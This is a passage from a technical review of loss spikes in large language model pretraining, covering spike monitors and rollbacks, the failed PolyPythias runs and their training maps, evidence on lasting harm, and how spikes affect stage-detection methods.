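| 1,248 | 1.05 | 0.91 | 1.60 | No |
| 1,249 | 1.30 | 0.91 | 1.30 | No |
| 1,250 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.30 | No |
| 1,251 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.30 | Yes |

The highest loss, at step 1,245, does not trigger the monitor because the loss at the next step is normal. The lower but longer spike that starts at step 1,248 triggers it after four steps.

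The formula can also return the run to a checkpoint saved during the spike. In this example, if $t_{\text{spike}}$ is the step at which the monitor detects the spike, 1,251, the run goes back to step 1,250, which is in the middle of the spike. K2-Horizon's version counts from the first flagged step. If that means the start of the high stretch, step 1,248, the run goes back to step 1,000. With a ten-step window and 250 steps between checkpoints, a checkpoint would fall inside the window in about 4% of cases.

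### Why the monitor acts on width

A restart uses extra compute, and most spikes end without one. With checkpoints every 250 steps, a restart repeats 125 steps on average, so restarting after each of the 83 episodes on the flagship's accepted trajectory in phase 1 would have repeated about 10,000 steps, or 5% of the phase. Some of those replays might have spiked too. Restarting is worth the extra compute for wide spikes because, in the K2 team's experience, they sometimes hurt performance on later tests.

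Width alone would also be a poor trigger. After a change of data, for example, the loss can settle at a higher level even though nothing is wrong with the run, and the peak condition keeps the monitor from responding. The same condition makes the monitor slow to detect a gradual divergence.

Fixed thresholds suit only one range of losses. In the flagship's second phase, which used new data, the average loss was still 1.01 at step 50,000 and 0.98 at the end. With a floor of 0.97, nearly every window would have counted as high for most of that phase, and a single step with a loss above 1.2 would then have stopped the run. The K2-Horizon team notes that the thresholds need retuning when the loss range shifts. A floor set relative to the rolling median, which the team's spike detector already uses, would adjust automatically.

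The flagship's monitor ran every 30 minutes and checked the last 35 minutes of losses, so a spike that crossed the boundary between two checks still appeared whole in one of them. The monitor's rule was to return to the last checkpoint before the spike. This is usually also the latest checkpoint, so the rule usually amounts to a restart. Engineers could go back further by hand. For the wide spike that began at step 84,114, the rule selects step 84,000, but the run resumed from about step 82,000. Of the flagship's 40 rollbacks in pretraining, 35 followed a spike episode.

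### The replays near step 199,500

Late in phase 1, near step 199,555, the flagship's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500 and spiked again. Ten attempts followed the original failure. Six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked between steps 199,538 and 199,542.

The engineers then rolled back to step 196,000, and this time the run passed the same point without a spike. Four later resumes at step 199,500, presumably from the new checkpoint that the replay had saved there, also passed it without a spike.

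Spikes soon returned near steps 199,860 and 199,900, and then near step 200,520. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times and got past this stretch only after a rollback to step 200,000.

The monitor can resume from the same checkpoint any number of times. The K2-Horizon team deliberately set no limit so that repeated failures at one step would alert an engineer to a bad checkpoint. The idea is reasonable, but forty attempts is more than an alert should need.

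### Data and model state as joint causes

The state saved at step 199,500 clearly mattered. Before the deeper rollback, five of six attempts spiked at that point, and afterwards none of five did. If all the attempts had been equally likely to spike, the chance of all five spikes falling in the first set would have been only about 1%. *K2-Horizon* mentions no skipped data at these resumes, so the later attempts presumably used the same batches. If so, those batches alone could not cause the spike.

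They may still have triggered it. The five onsets were within five steps of each other, as one would expect if a vulnerable model was trained on the same difficult batch each time. Data can affect the loss at predictable steps. In Mellum 2's training, duplicates sat at about the same place in each of 16 equal parts of the data, and the loss dipped 16 times per phase. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* also traces two upward spikes at the very start of training to sequences with very little variety, such as a single token repeated throughout.

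However, a run restarted from a checkpoint can also spike after a fixed number of steps without any special batch, if an instability is already growing in the saved weights or in Adam's averages. Every replay would then start at the same point in that growth and spike after about the same number of steps, here about 40, whatever text it trains on. The timing of the spikes can't separate this explanation from the first. In the MIST chemistry models, the loss also jumped and did not recover unaided. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* reports that the developers could not trace these jumps to particular training examples, and that changing the tokenizer did not remove them.

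K2-Horizon does not report a test that loads the failing checkpoint and trains on different batches. If the loss still spiked after about 40 steps, the text in the original batches would not be the trigger. If it didn't, and a parallel run on the original batches did spike, there would be good evidence that both the checkpoint and the text contribute. Outsiders may be unable to run this test because the checkpoints kept long-term are generally 5,000 steps apart.

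The new spikes after step 199,800 suggest that the deeper rollback got the model past one unstable stretch but left it prone to others. In BigScience's 104B trial, changing the random seed similarly usually just moved the instability elsewhere.

### Skipping the update and returning the data

The Ling team tries to avoid returning to an earlier checkpoint. When its system detects a loss spike, it skips that step's update and mixes the batch's text into randomly chosen later batches. If the spike continues, the system lowers the learning rate for the affected step.

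Skipping an update can work because the program computes the loss before it changes the weights. If an odd batch caused the high loss, the weights are still undamaged and the next batch should have a normal loss. If earlier updates damaged the weights, every new batch will have a high loss, and skipping those updates leaves the damaged weights unchanged. A lower learning rate limits further damage but doesn't undo existing damage. Ling's method therefore suits narrow spikes better than wide ones, for which a team probably still needs a rollback.

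Compared with PaLM's procedure, the method loses almost no compute and keeps the text. It could also show, on a much larger scale, how often the returned text causes another spike in a later model, which is the question Google's developers asked. *Every FLOP Counts* doesn't give that figure. It shows a better training-loss curve with the method and reports steady gains on benchmarks. These results are encouraging, though the gains could partly reflect other changes made during the run.

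Ling's training system can also discard part of an update. Its workers train separately for a while and then combine their changes, and the system leaves out any change that looks abnormal. If one worker trains on a bad stretch of text, the run loses only that worker's contribution to the update.

*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends rolling back to an average of several checkpoints from before the spike instead of a single checkpoint. In a test on small models, the researchers deliberately caused a spike after which training did not return to its earlier course. When they resumed from the average of three checkpoints saved before the collapse, the loss continued along its original course. Averaging probably helps because weights trained at a high learning rate move around a region of low loss, and their average lies closer to its centre. Averaging might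 have offered a way past the bad checkpoint at step 199,500, but the test is weak evidence for that because it used small models that the researchers destabilized on purpose.

### What a deep rollback costs

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight for each token, two to make the prediction and four to compute the gradient. We can use this figure to roughly estimate the compute used in the longest stretches of discarded training. For the K2-65B rows, we assume that the team trained each branch for as long as the release notes indicate.

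| Erased stretch | Steps | Tokens | Share of main pretraining | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-65B, first spike | about 32,000 | 132 billion | 9.4% | 5.2 × 10²² |
| K2-65B, second spike | about 7,400 | 31 billion | 2.2% | 1.2 × 10²² |
| K2-Horizon 7B, deepest rollback | 22,124 | 441 billion | 2.0% | 1.8 × 10²² |
| K2-Horizon flagship, deepest rollback | 4,217 | 141 billion | 0.9% | 2.0 × 10²² |

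K2-65B trained on 480 A100 GPUs. If they ran at 45% of their peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, training the first spiked branch took about nine days. Not all of that time was wasted, since the team trained past the spikes partly so that others could study them.

The flagship's deepest rollback discarded less than 1% of its pretraining, but about as many operations as the 7B model's, which discarded five times as many steps. The repeated attempts from step 200,500 used less compute. Each ran about 20 steps before the spike, so forty attempts come to about 800 steps, plus the time to load the checkpoint onto every GPU each time. The rollback to step 200,000 that finally worked repeated only about 520 steps, so trying it after the first few failures would have saved compute and time.

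## Two spiking runs among the fifty PolyPythias

Teams that train large models usually abandon a branch after a damaging spike, so outsiders rarely see how the model would have turned out. Two of the fifty small PolyPythias runs spiked but still trained to the end, so each finished model can be compared with eight others of the same size from stable runs. Both performed poorly, but the comparison doesn't show that the spikes were the cause.

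### Five sizes and ten seeds

The PolyPythias extend Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI built to study how training unfolds. According to *Pythia* (2023), its developers trained each model only once because training with 25 random seeds would have cost about $10 million in compute. Van der Wal and colleagues later added nine seeds at each of the five smallest sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), bringing the total to ten runs per size.

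Every run lasts 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens, and has 154 checkpoints. These cover step 0 (before training), the ten powers of two from 1 to 512, and every 1,000th step.

The seed determines both the starting weights and the batches. The program shuffles whole documents before cutting them into training sequences, so a new seed changes the contents of the sequences as well as their order. If two runs turn out differently, the cause could be either the starting weights or the batches.

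The release also includes six extra 160M runs, each meant to change only the starting weights or only the data order. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the runs labelled as having new starting weights change neither. The researchers trained replacements.

### The two outliers

To find unusual runs, van der Wal and colleagues tested the final checkpoints on four benchmarks: ARC (Easy) and SciQ for science questions, Piqa for everyday physics, and LAMBADA for predicting the last word of a passage. For each benchmark and model size, they flagged any run whose accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean of the ten seeds. They flagged only seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model, which were also the only two runs in which they saw loss spikes.

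This is unlikely to be a coincidence. If spikes and low accuracy were unrelated, the two spiking runs would match the two outliers by chance once in 1,225 cases, or once in 45 counting only the 410M runs. But *PolyPythias* gives no threshold for a spike, and the researchers may have looked harder at the loss curves of runs they already knew were poor. A detector like the one in *K2-Horizon* might find narrow spikes in the other 48 runs, which anyone could check because the loss logs are public.

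### How a training map works

Van der Wal and colleagues then examined the weights with a method from Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*. The method reduces a run to a short sequence of numbered states:

1. For each checkpoint, compute 14 statistics of the weights and biases, such as their means, variances and norms.
2. Standardize each statistic to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
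3. Fit a hidden Markov model to the sequences of statistics from all the runs of one size.
4. Use the fitted model to assign one state to each checkpoint. The resulting sequence is the run's training map.

A hidden Markov model assumes that a run is always in one of a few states that nobody observes directly. Each state has its own typical statistics, and the next state depends only on the current one. The probability of a sequence of states $s$ and statistics $z$ over $T$ checkpoints is

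$$p(s_1)\,p(z_1\mid s_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T} p(s_t\mid s_{t-1})\,p(z_t\mid s_t)$$

where each $p(z_t \mid s_t)$ is a normal distribution in 14 dimensions. A standard algorithm, Baum–Welch, estimates these distributions and the probabilities of moving between states. The fit uses neither the loss nor any benchmark score, so the states start out as numbers without a meaning.

Hu and colleagues chose the number of states with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues used five states at every model size because five was close to the best value for each. Hu and colleagues standardized the statistics for each run separately, whereas Van der Wal and colleagues standardized them across seeds, so a run with extreme weights changes the scale for the other seeds' runs.

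An experiment by Hu and colleagues provides evidence that instability can alter a training map. They trained an image classifier with 40 seeds, and every run passed through the states in the same order. When they removed batch normalization and the shortcut connections, which help stabilize training, different seeds took different paths.

### The abnormal paths

In the eight stable 410M runs and all the smaller models, training passed through the states in order from 0 to 4. Seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model entered state 2 early and skipped from there to state 4. They then returned to states 0 and 1, and their accuracy dropped sharply.

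Changes in singular values are among the main drivers of these transitions. The singular values of a weight matrix are the amounts by which it stretches its input in different directions. For example, a matrix that triples its input in one direction and halves it in another has singular values of 3 and 0.5. The table lists the three most influential changes for each transition, in standard deviations.

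| Transition | Runs | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | Stable only | Variance of weights −0.50, median bias −0.44, L2 norm of weights −0.42 |
| 2 to 4 | Outliers only | Variance of biases +1.79, variance of singular values +1.71, largest singular value +1.41 |
| 4 to 0 | Outliers only | Variance of singular values −2.99, ratio of L1 to L2 norm +2.76, variance of biases −2.43 |
| 4 to 1 | Outliers only | Variance of singular values −2.21, ratio of L1 to L2 norm +2.20, largest singular value −1.94 |

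The outliers' weight matrices therefore began to stretch some directions much more than others, and then this difference collapsed. The statistics are averages over many matrices, so they can't show whether the problem started in a single layer, such as one of the early layers implicated in several accounts of Adam's instability.

State 4 is also the final state of the stable runs, which reach it around step 114,000 on average. By these 14 statistics, a failing run just before its collapse looked more like a finished stable run than like one in the middle of training.

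The return to state 0 means that the summary statistics resembled those of an early checkpoint, and many different sets of weights could produce such statistics. The hidden Markov model also has to assign every checkpoint to one of its five states, even a checkpoint unlike anything in a stable run. A return to an earlier state is therefore good evidence that the weights changed a lot, but weak evidence that the model went back to an earlier stage of learning.

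### What the R-squared of 0.99 shows

To relate the maps to performance, van der Wal and colleagues counted each run's checkpoints in each state. They then used linear regression to predict the run's average standardized accuracy on the four benchmarks from the five counts. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in this average that the regression accounts for.

| Model size | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| 14M | 0.75 |
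| 31M | 0.64 |
| 70M | 0.41 |
| 160M | 0.03 |
| 410M | 0.99 |

Each of these values comes from only ten runs. Because the five counts always add up to 154, the regression has four free counts and a constant, or five parameters for ten data points. Even if the counts were pure noise, the regression would reach an $R^2$ of about 0.44 on average, so the 70M result is no better than chance.

The 0.99 is far above that level, but it comes almost entirely from the two outliers. The paper's table labels its values regression coefficients, but they are probably the predicted scores, since there is one per run instead of one per state and they add up to zero. Seed 4 has a value of −2.80, seed 3 has −0.57, and the other eight runs range from 0.29 to 0.49. Singling out seed 4 and giving the other nine runs their average would account for about 91% of the variation in these values. Treating seed 3 separately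 as well raises the figure to more than 99%. The map can be used to identify the two failures, but it is almost no help in predicting which of the healthy runs will do best.

The same values suggest that seed 3 failed much less badly than seed 4, and they raise a question about the rule that flagged both. Among ten runs, two can't both be more than two standard deviations below the mean on the same benchmark, because two equally bad runs raise the standard deviation enough that each is at most 2.0 standard deviations below. Spike detectors have the same masking problem. Seed 3 would therefore have had to pass the threshold on a different benchmark from seed 4. But the four benchmarks gave nearly the same pattern across the ten runs, since the averaged scores have a variance of 0.98 out of a possible 1. Either seed 3 missed the threshold or the researchers calculated it in some other way.

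A test across model sizes supports the maps better. The researchers fitted hidden Markov models to the smaller models and used them to assign states to the 410M checkpoints. The regression reached an $R^2$ of 0.96 or 0.97 with states from the 31M, 70M and 160M models, but only 0.18 with states from the 14M model. None of the smaller runs had spiked, so states learned from healthy training could separate the failing runs. The abnormal paths are therefore less likely to have appeared only because the outliers influenced the fit.

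Even so, the regression in this test used the final scores of the same ten 410M runs, so it did not predict those scores in advance. Hu and colleagues likewise say that their own regressions relate the states to how quickly a model learned and do not forecast it. When van der Wal and colleagues tried to predict final accuracy from part of a run, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. Stopping a bad run at that point would save at most 16% of its compute, and measuring the model's accuracy directly would be simpler.

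### Whether the spikes came first

Van der Wal and colleagues report that the outliers left the usual path long before their benchmark scores fell. The loss spikes may therefore be a symptom of a problem already developing in the weights. That would fit accounts in which a model becomes vulnerable before it spikes.

The outliers first looked unusual when they entered state 2 early, but this order of events is uncertain because the stable 410M runs also varied widely in when they entered that state. The stable runs entered it at step 35,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 24,000 steps, compared with only 800 for the 160M model. An alarm based on early entry could easily go off in a healthy 410M run, which may be one reason the partial maps predicted so poorly.

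The measurements are also too far apart to show whether the spikes came before the changes of state. The researchers tested accuracy only at every tenth checkpoint in the main part of training, so a drop could appear in the scores nearly 10,000 steps after it happened. An early, narrow spike could have fallen between two checkpoints and pushed the weights off course before any change appeared on the map. Someone could check this by comparing the exact steps of the spikes in the public logs with the changes of state.

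The original cause of the two failures is unknown. The team released one shuffled dataset per seed, so the smaller models with seeds 3 and 4 were presumably trained on the same batches as the failed runs, and none of them spiked. The text alone was therefore probably not enough to cause the failures. Both failures occurred at the largest size, which would happen about 4% of the time if size made no difference, so they are some evidence that larger models are less stable. The starting weights may also have contributed. Retraining the 410M model with the starting weights of seed 3 and the text of a seed that did not spike, and then the reverse, would help separate the effects of weights and text.

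### Later studies of the same seeds

The final models also differ in how they predict ordinary text. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, recorded the probability each model gave to each of 10,000 texts and used these to estimate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between models, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. At the end of training, two healthy 410M runs typically differed by about 0.12 bits per byte of text. Seeds 3 and 4 were much further from all the other runs, and Kishino and colleagues excluded both from their main analysis.

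This result strengthens the case that both models ended up abnormal, because it doesn't depend on the four benchmarks or the two-standard-deviation rule. It still can't show whether the spikes caused the abnormality. Kishino and colleagues write that they detected the spikes through KL divergence, but they actually detected two unusual finished models. The information about the spikes came from van der Wal and colleagues.

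Their work also gives two reasons for caution about detectors that use only the weights. First, weights can move a lot while predictions hardly change. Late in the original 410M run, when the interval between checkpoints grew tenfold, the squared distance between the weights grew about 13-fold, but the KL divergence only about 1.4-fold. Second, a saved file can be faulty. In Pythia 1B, the checkpoint at step 116,000 is abnormally far from its neighbors, probably because it was not saved properly. On a training map, such a file could look like a brief departure from the normal path.

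Another study, *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025), kept one of the outliers. It measured how similar the predictions of different seeds are during training and found four phases. The models start out alike, become more similar as they learn word frequencies, grow apart as they begin to use context, and then slowly become more similar again if they are large enough.

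To save compute, Fehlauer and colleagues used only seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so four of the ten pairs of 410M models include the spiking seed 3. If seed 3 was already far from its siblings by the last checkpoint they used, their 410M average understates how similar the non-spiking models become. That would not undermine their finding that larger models become similar again faster, because including seed 3 would weaken that trend. They also report that the loss fell steadily throughout training, but after step 1,000 they used only checkpoints at doubling intervals, with none between steps 64,000 and 128,000. If the loss spiked in that gap and recovered by the next checkpoint, their results would not show it.

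## Whether a spike changes what the model has learned

The two failed PolyPythias runs ended with low benchmark scores and unusual predictions. Most spikes do less damage, and whether they have a lasting effect depends on which of three things a researcher checks: whether the loss returns to its earlier course, whether the model regains its abilities, or whether its internal structure (representations, attention patterns and unusually large features) is what it would have been without the spike. Almost all the published evidence concerns the loss and the abilities.

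After a spike, the loss can return to its earlier level and still be higher than it would have been without the spike. In BigScience's 104B trial, the loss took about 2,000 iterations to return to its level before a huge spike. An undisturbed run would have kept improving during those iterations, so the model was probably still well behind when its loss recovered.

### Why the comparison needs a run without the spike

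Comparing checkpoints from before and after a spike can show that a model has lost an ability, but not whether the spike altered the model's internal structure, because that structure also changes in normal training. If an attention head behaves differently 5,000 steps later, the spike may have changed it, or the head may have changed anyway. If the head behaves the same, the spike may have delayed a change that would otherwise have happened.

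The right comparison is with a run that starts from the same checkpoint, with the same optimizer state and batches, and doesn't spike. Rounding differences make even two healthy replays drift apart, so a fair test needs two of them. If $D$ measures how much two models differ, for example in their predictions, the effect of the spike is roughly

$$D(\text{spiked}, \text{healthy}_1) - D(\text{healthy}_1, \text{healthy}_2)$$

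The result also depends on which steps are compared. If a spike only delayed learning by 2,000 steps, the spiked model will differ from the healthy model at the same step, but it should resemble the healthy model from 2,000 steps earlier. If it doesn't resemble the healthy model at any step, the spike probably changed what the model learned as well as when it learned it.

Structural differences can matter even when the loss looks normal. To study the drift in output scores that z-loss counteracts, Chen and colleagues trained models with 28 million parameters at a very high learning rate, on about 28 times the compute-optimal amount of text. The output scores grew in every run that used AdamW throughout, but training failed only when the output layer used bf16 and stayed stable when it used 32-bit precision.

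Two models with the same loss can therefore be at different distances from failure. Adam caused that drift without any spike. However, a 162-million-parameter model with fast spikes also had large swings and growth in its output scores. It would be worth checking how much of that growth remains after a spike.

### Runs that trained on through their spikes

*OLMo-7B-Twin-2T* is the best example of a model that seems unharmed by its loss spikes. Ai2 let the run continue because the loss always recovered, and by 2 trillion tokens the model's average benchmark score was nearly the same as its sibling's.

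Benchmarks are too coarse to rule out a small loss of ability, though. On a test with 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the difference between two separately trained models has a standard error of about 2 points. Averaging eight such tests reduces that to about 0.7 points, which is still too large to detect a half-point loss. The two runs also differed in batch size and hardware. Ai2's public metrics include benchmark and perplexity results recorded during training, which outsiders could use to look for drops in performance after individual spikes.

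Comparing the model with its sibling can't show whether the spike changed its internal structure, because the two models started from different random weights. Their neurons and attention heads wouldn't correspond even if neither run had spiked.

Other large runs also suggest that narrow spikes do little harm. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* went through 154 spike episodes on its accepted pretraining trajectory, most of them short, and still became a usable model. *Every FLOP Counts* reports little effect from narrow spikes, but Ling's training system skips the update when it detects a spike. If that system was already running when the team observed this, the skipped updates may partly explain the small effect.

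Preventing narrow spikes can do more harm than the spikes. Chen and colleagues found that in small models, excluding the highest-loss tokens from training, as few as 0.2% of all tokens, removed the visible spikes but made the model learn less well, presumably because some hard-to-predict tokens are worth learning. Skipping the batches that triggered spikes, or restoring an earlier optimizer state, only postponed the next spike.

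Chen and colleagues had more success when they added learned scales to the normalization layers. In five pairs of runs with the same seed and settings apart from the scales, the scales greatly reduced the fast spikes. This comparison can't isolate the effect of a spike on the finished model, because any difference could also come from the scales.

### Evidence that wide spikes do harm

Wide spikes give bad updates more time to accumulate. K2-65B's learning rate was about 0.000094 when its first major spike began. If every update pushed a weight in the same direction, the weight would move by 0.0004 in a four-step spike and by 0.009 in a hundred-step spike. A weight of 0.02 would therefore change by 2% in the shorter spike and 47% in the longer one.

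The developers who report harm give few numbers. *Every FLOP Counts* reports near-chance benchmark results, which would mean about 25% on questions with four options. Liu and colleagues simply call K2-65B's long spikes "destructive". *K2-V2* reports only that wide spikes sometimes hurt performance on later tasks, so some had no visible effect on those tasks.

None of these reports establishes whether the harm is permanent. A model does badly on benchmarks while its loss is far above normal, just as it did early in training. To show lasting harm, a team has to test the model again after the loss has come down. Most teams return to an earlier checkpoint before then, which makes the long-term effects of wide spikes hard to study.

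BLOOM's 200-step spike shows that a wide spike need not ruin a run, but there was no second run to show how well the model would have done without the spike.

In the Marin 32B run, the loss failed to return to its old plateau after the "Bad Spike", which was tiny in absolute terms. The spike may not have caused this apparent lasting harm. When the team restarted from step 80,000 with the Muon optimizer, the loss made a similar shift a little later. Both branches shared earlier weights, so the problem may already have been developing in those weights, with the spike as its first visible sign.

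Marin's rescue also suggests that the many earlier spikes did little permanent damage to the loss. The team kept the weights those spikes had affected and added QK-norm. The model caught up within a few hundred steps, and its loss settled slightly below its previous course. This would have been unlikely if the damage were irreparable. But QK-norm may have improved learning enough to hide a small amount of lasting damage.

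The evidence for lasting harm to abilities is strongest in the two PolyPythias outliers, although their spikes may have been only a symptom.

### The paired checkpoints from K2-65B

LLM360's release of checkpoints from the two major K2-65B spikes is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in a large model. For every spiked checkpoint, LLM360 also published the normal checkpoint from the same point in training. It lists ten pairs for the first spike. The two branches split at the first pair, checkpoint 160, so only the other nine pairs can differ. The last pair comes about 70 billion tokens after the split.

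Both model cards link to charts of scores on LLM360's evaluation suite, but neither card gives any scores itself. There is no known study of the pairs' internal structure, although LLM360 released the pairs for this kind of research.

LLM360's notes are unclear about when the loss was high, so anyone who uses the pairs needs to check this first. If the loss stayed high throughout, all nine later checkpoints come from during the spike and can show what a model loses then, but not what it regains afterwards. If the loss came down sooner, some of the nine may come from after the recovery, and those would be the most valuable checkpoints in the release.

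A simple way to compare two paired models is to mix their weights in different proportions:

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{normal}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{spiked}}$$

A researcher can measure the loss on the same text as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. If the loss changes smoothly from one model's level to the other's, the spiked model has probably stayed in the same region of good solutions. If the loss rises well above both levels in between, the spike may have moved the model to a different region. The release contains no second healthy replay from checkpoint 160, so it would be hard to tell how much of any difference comes from ordinary drift.

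The finished K2-65B comes from the normal branch, so its benchmark scores are not evidence of whether a model can recover from a wide spike. Checkpoint 160 was 44% of the way through the main stage of training. The spiked branch might have caught up during the remaining 56%, but the team stopped it long before the stage ended.

### Shrinking activations and outlier features in OLMo

Merrill (2024), in *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, tracked two possible signs of internal damage through the training of OLMo 7B 0724, a model from before the OLMo 2 redesign. The first was the overall size of the weights and activations, and the second was outlier features, which are entries of the activation vector that are far larger than the rest.

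Merrill ran 500 documents through each checkpoint and recorded the activations at different layers. They shrank over the course of training in every layer except the last, where they levelled off, and they were smallest in the early layers. The weights also shrank overall, contrary to an earlier finding on T5, a Google language model. To detect outliers among $n$ values, Merrill used a ratio of two norms:

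$$\sqrt n\;\frac{\lVert x\rVert_2}{\lVert x\rVert_1}$$

The ratio of the root mean square to the mean absolute value equals 1 when all the values have the same size, and about 1.25 when they follow a normal distribution with mean zero. If 10 of 4,096 otherwise equal values are 30 times as large as the rest, the ratio is 1.67.

By this measure, outlier features emerged early in training, mostly in the first layers. In the embedding layer, 10 entries ended above their initial range. Beyond layer 12, no layer had more than one such entry. The typical activation was therefore shrinking while a few grew, which makes low-precision arithmetic harder because one scale has to cover both.

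Merrill suggests that small activations and outlier features may both have destabilized the run, but doesn't compare their timing with individual spikes. The outliers appeared early, so they probably preceded many of the spikes, but that doesn't show the outliers caused them. The activations shrank throughout training, both before and after instability. The analysis also had no matched run without spikes for comparison.

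Experiments that changed the embeddings provide better evidence about which came first. Takase and colleagues prevented spikes by enlarging the vectors that enter the first layer, and Ai2 reduced its spike score by removing weight decay from the embeddings. Small embeddings can therefore help cause spikes. The records covered here include no comparable experiment on outlier features. Earlier research had found these features in other pretrained models, so finding them after a spike wouldn't show that the spike produced them. Counting them in both members of each K2-65B pair would be a better test.

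### Spikes that improve a model

Some research on smaller networks suggests that spikes can be beneficial. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (*Catapults in SGD*, 2023) studied networks trained with plain gradient descent and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a random batch at each step. A catapult is a spike that begins when the learning rate is too high for the local curvature and ends because training moves to a region with lower curvature.

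A model with two weights, $u$ and $v$, shows how this works. Suppose its output is $uv$, the target is 0, and the loss is $\tfrac12(uv)^2$. Near zero loss, the largest curvature is about $u^2+v^2$, so a learning rate of 1 is stable only if that sum is below 2. Starting from $uv = 0.1$ and $u^2+v^2 = 3$, gradient descent gives:

| Step | Loss | $u^2+v^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 2.99 |
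| 2 | 0.075 | 2.95 |
| 3 | 0.244 | 2.79 |
| 4 | 0.415 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 0.058 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.009 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.26 |

The loss rises more than eightyfold, then falls below its starting value. The weights are now in a much flatter region, where the same learning rate is safe.

In larger networks, Zhu and colleagues split the error into directions according to how quickly training changes each one. With a squared-error loss, each step multiplies the error $r_i$ in direction $i$ by approximately

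$$1 - \frac{2\eta\lambda_i}{n}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the strength of that direction, $n$ is the number of training examples, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. They trained a five-layer network on 128 small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset at a learning rate of 6, when the stability limit was 3.6. The error in the strongest direction therefore changes sign and initially grows 2.3-fold at each step. In a direction half as strong, it shrinks by a third. In the experiments, the spike appeared only in the few strongest directions, while the rest of the error kept falling almost without interruption. This is a good explanation of how a network can recover so quickly, because most of what it has learned stays intact during the spike.

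With SGD, the stability limit on the learning rate varies from batch to batch, and the learning rate exceeds it more often when batches are smaller. In three types of network, the learning rate was above the batch's limit at 95% to 97% of the steps where the loss rose. Smaller batches also led to better results on new data. The table shows a two-layer network on an artificial task, where a batch of 2,000 covers the whole training set.

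| Batch size | Test loss | Feature alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 2,000 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

Feature alignment measures how much the network's output depends on the same inputs as the correct answer. If the correct answer is $x_1x_2$ and there are 100 inputs, a network that responds equally to all of them has an alignment of only about 0.14. Zhu and colleagues argue that catapults improve performance by raising this alignment. They found similar patterns on image datasets such as CelebA and SVHN. Catapults didn't help on tasks where the answer depends on every direction of the input.

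The evidence that catapults cause the improvement is incomplete. Batch size made little difference to performance at a learning rate twenty times lower, where catapults should disappear. But a lower learning rate also reduces the effect of random batch noise, and that noise alone could explain why small batches help. In the full-batch experiments, the researchers produced extra catapults by raising the learning rate, so those results can't separate the effect of catapults from that of a higher learning rate.

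The result also may not apply to language model pretraining. The networks were small and trained on limited datasets, where test performance can be much worse than training performance. A language model trains on much of its text only once or a few times, so its training loss is already close to its loss on new text, and a spike can do little to narrow the gap. Catapults also last only a few steps, so they are a poor model of wide spikes.

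With SGD at a fixed learning rate, the curvature has to fall before training is stable again. Adam can instead restore stability by taking smaller steps, without moving the model to a flatter region. In the small transformer in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, each spike ended with a sudden rise in the second moment for the embeddings and some attention weights, and a sharp drop in the loss. A hundredfold rise in the second moment makes a weight's steps ten times smaller for the same averaged gradient. The effect is temporary, because the large gradients' contribution to the second moment gradually decays.

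Zhu and colleagues included Adam in one comparison of optimizers, where better feature alignment was again associated with better test results, but that comparison didn't test whether spikes under Adam improve alignment. The closest experiment on a language model gives some evidence against a benefit from spikes. When Huang, Zhu and colleagues set outlying gradients to zero in a 60-million-parameter model, its final perplexity improved.

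## How methods that look for training stages should treat spikes

A loss spike can distort the results of methods that divide a training run into developmental stages. The kind of distortion depends on whether the method uses the loss, the weights and representations, or the shape of the loss landscape around the weights.

### Change points in the loss curve

Some developmental changes are visible in the loss. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports a small bump in the loss curve while induction heads form. These are attention heads that find an earlier copy of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Outside the bump, the loss falls at a steadily slowing rate.

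A detector has to tell such a bump from a spike. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), which studies how models learn syntax, looks for the sharpest bend in a metric $f$:

$$\operatorname{break}(f,\Delta)=\arg\max_t\;\big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

This is the step $t$ at which the slope increases most, measured over $\Delta$ steps. Suppose the loss is 0.90 at every measured checkpoint except one, which falls in a spike and has a loss of 1.40. The expression equals −1.0 at the spike and +0.5 one interval before and after it, so the formula puts the break beside the spike. A real bend, where the loss goes from falling by 0.02 per interval to falling by 0.01, scores only 0.01. If a checkpoint is missing, the method estimates its loss from neighbouring checkpoints, which can copy a spike to a step that didn't have one.

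Other detectors respond to the area under a spike. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses CUSUM, which adds up deviations from a reference level, and a change-point library called ruptures. In CUSUM, a four-step spike of 0.2 adds 0.8, as much as a lasting shift of 0.01 adds in 80 steps. The wide K2-Horizon spike that peaked at 5.4 would add at least 166, and the 0.01 shift would need 16,600 steps to add that much.

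That study applies its detectors to the gap in log perplexity between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A spike that raised the loss equally on both would leave the gap unchanged, so the gap is a safer measure than the loss itself.

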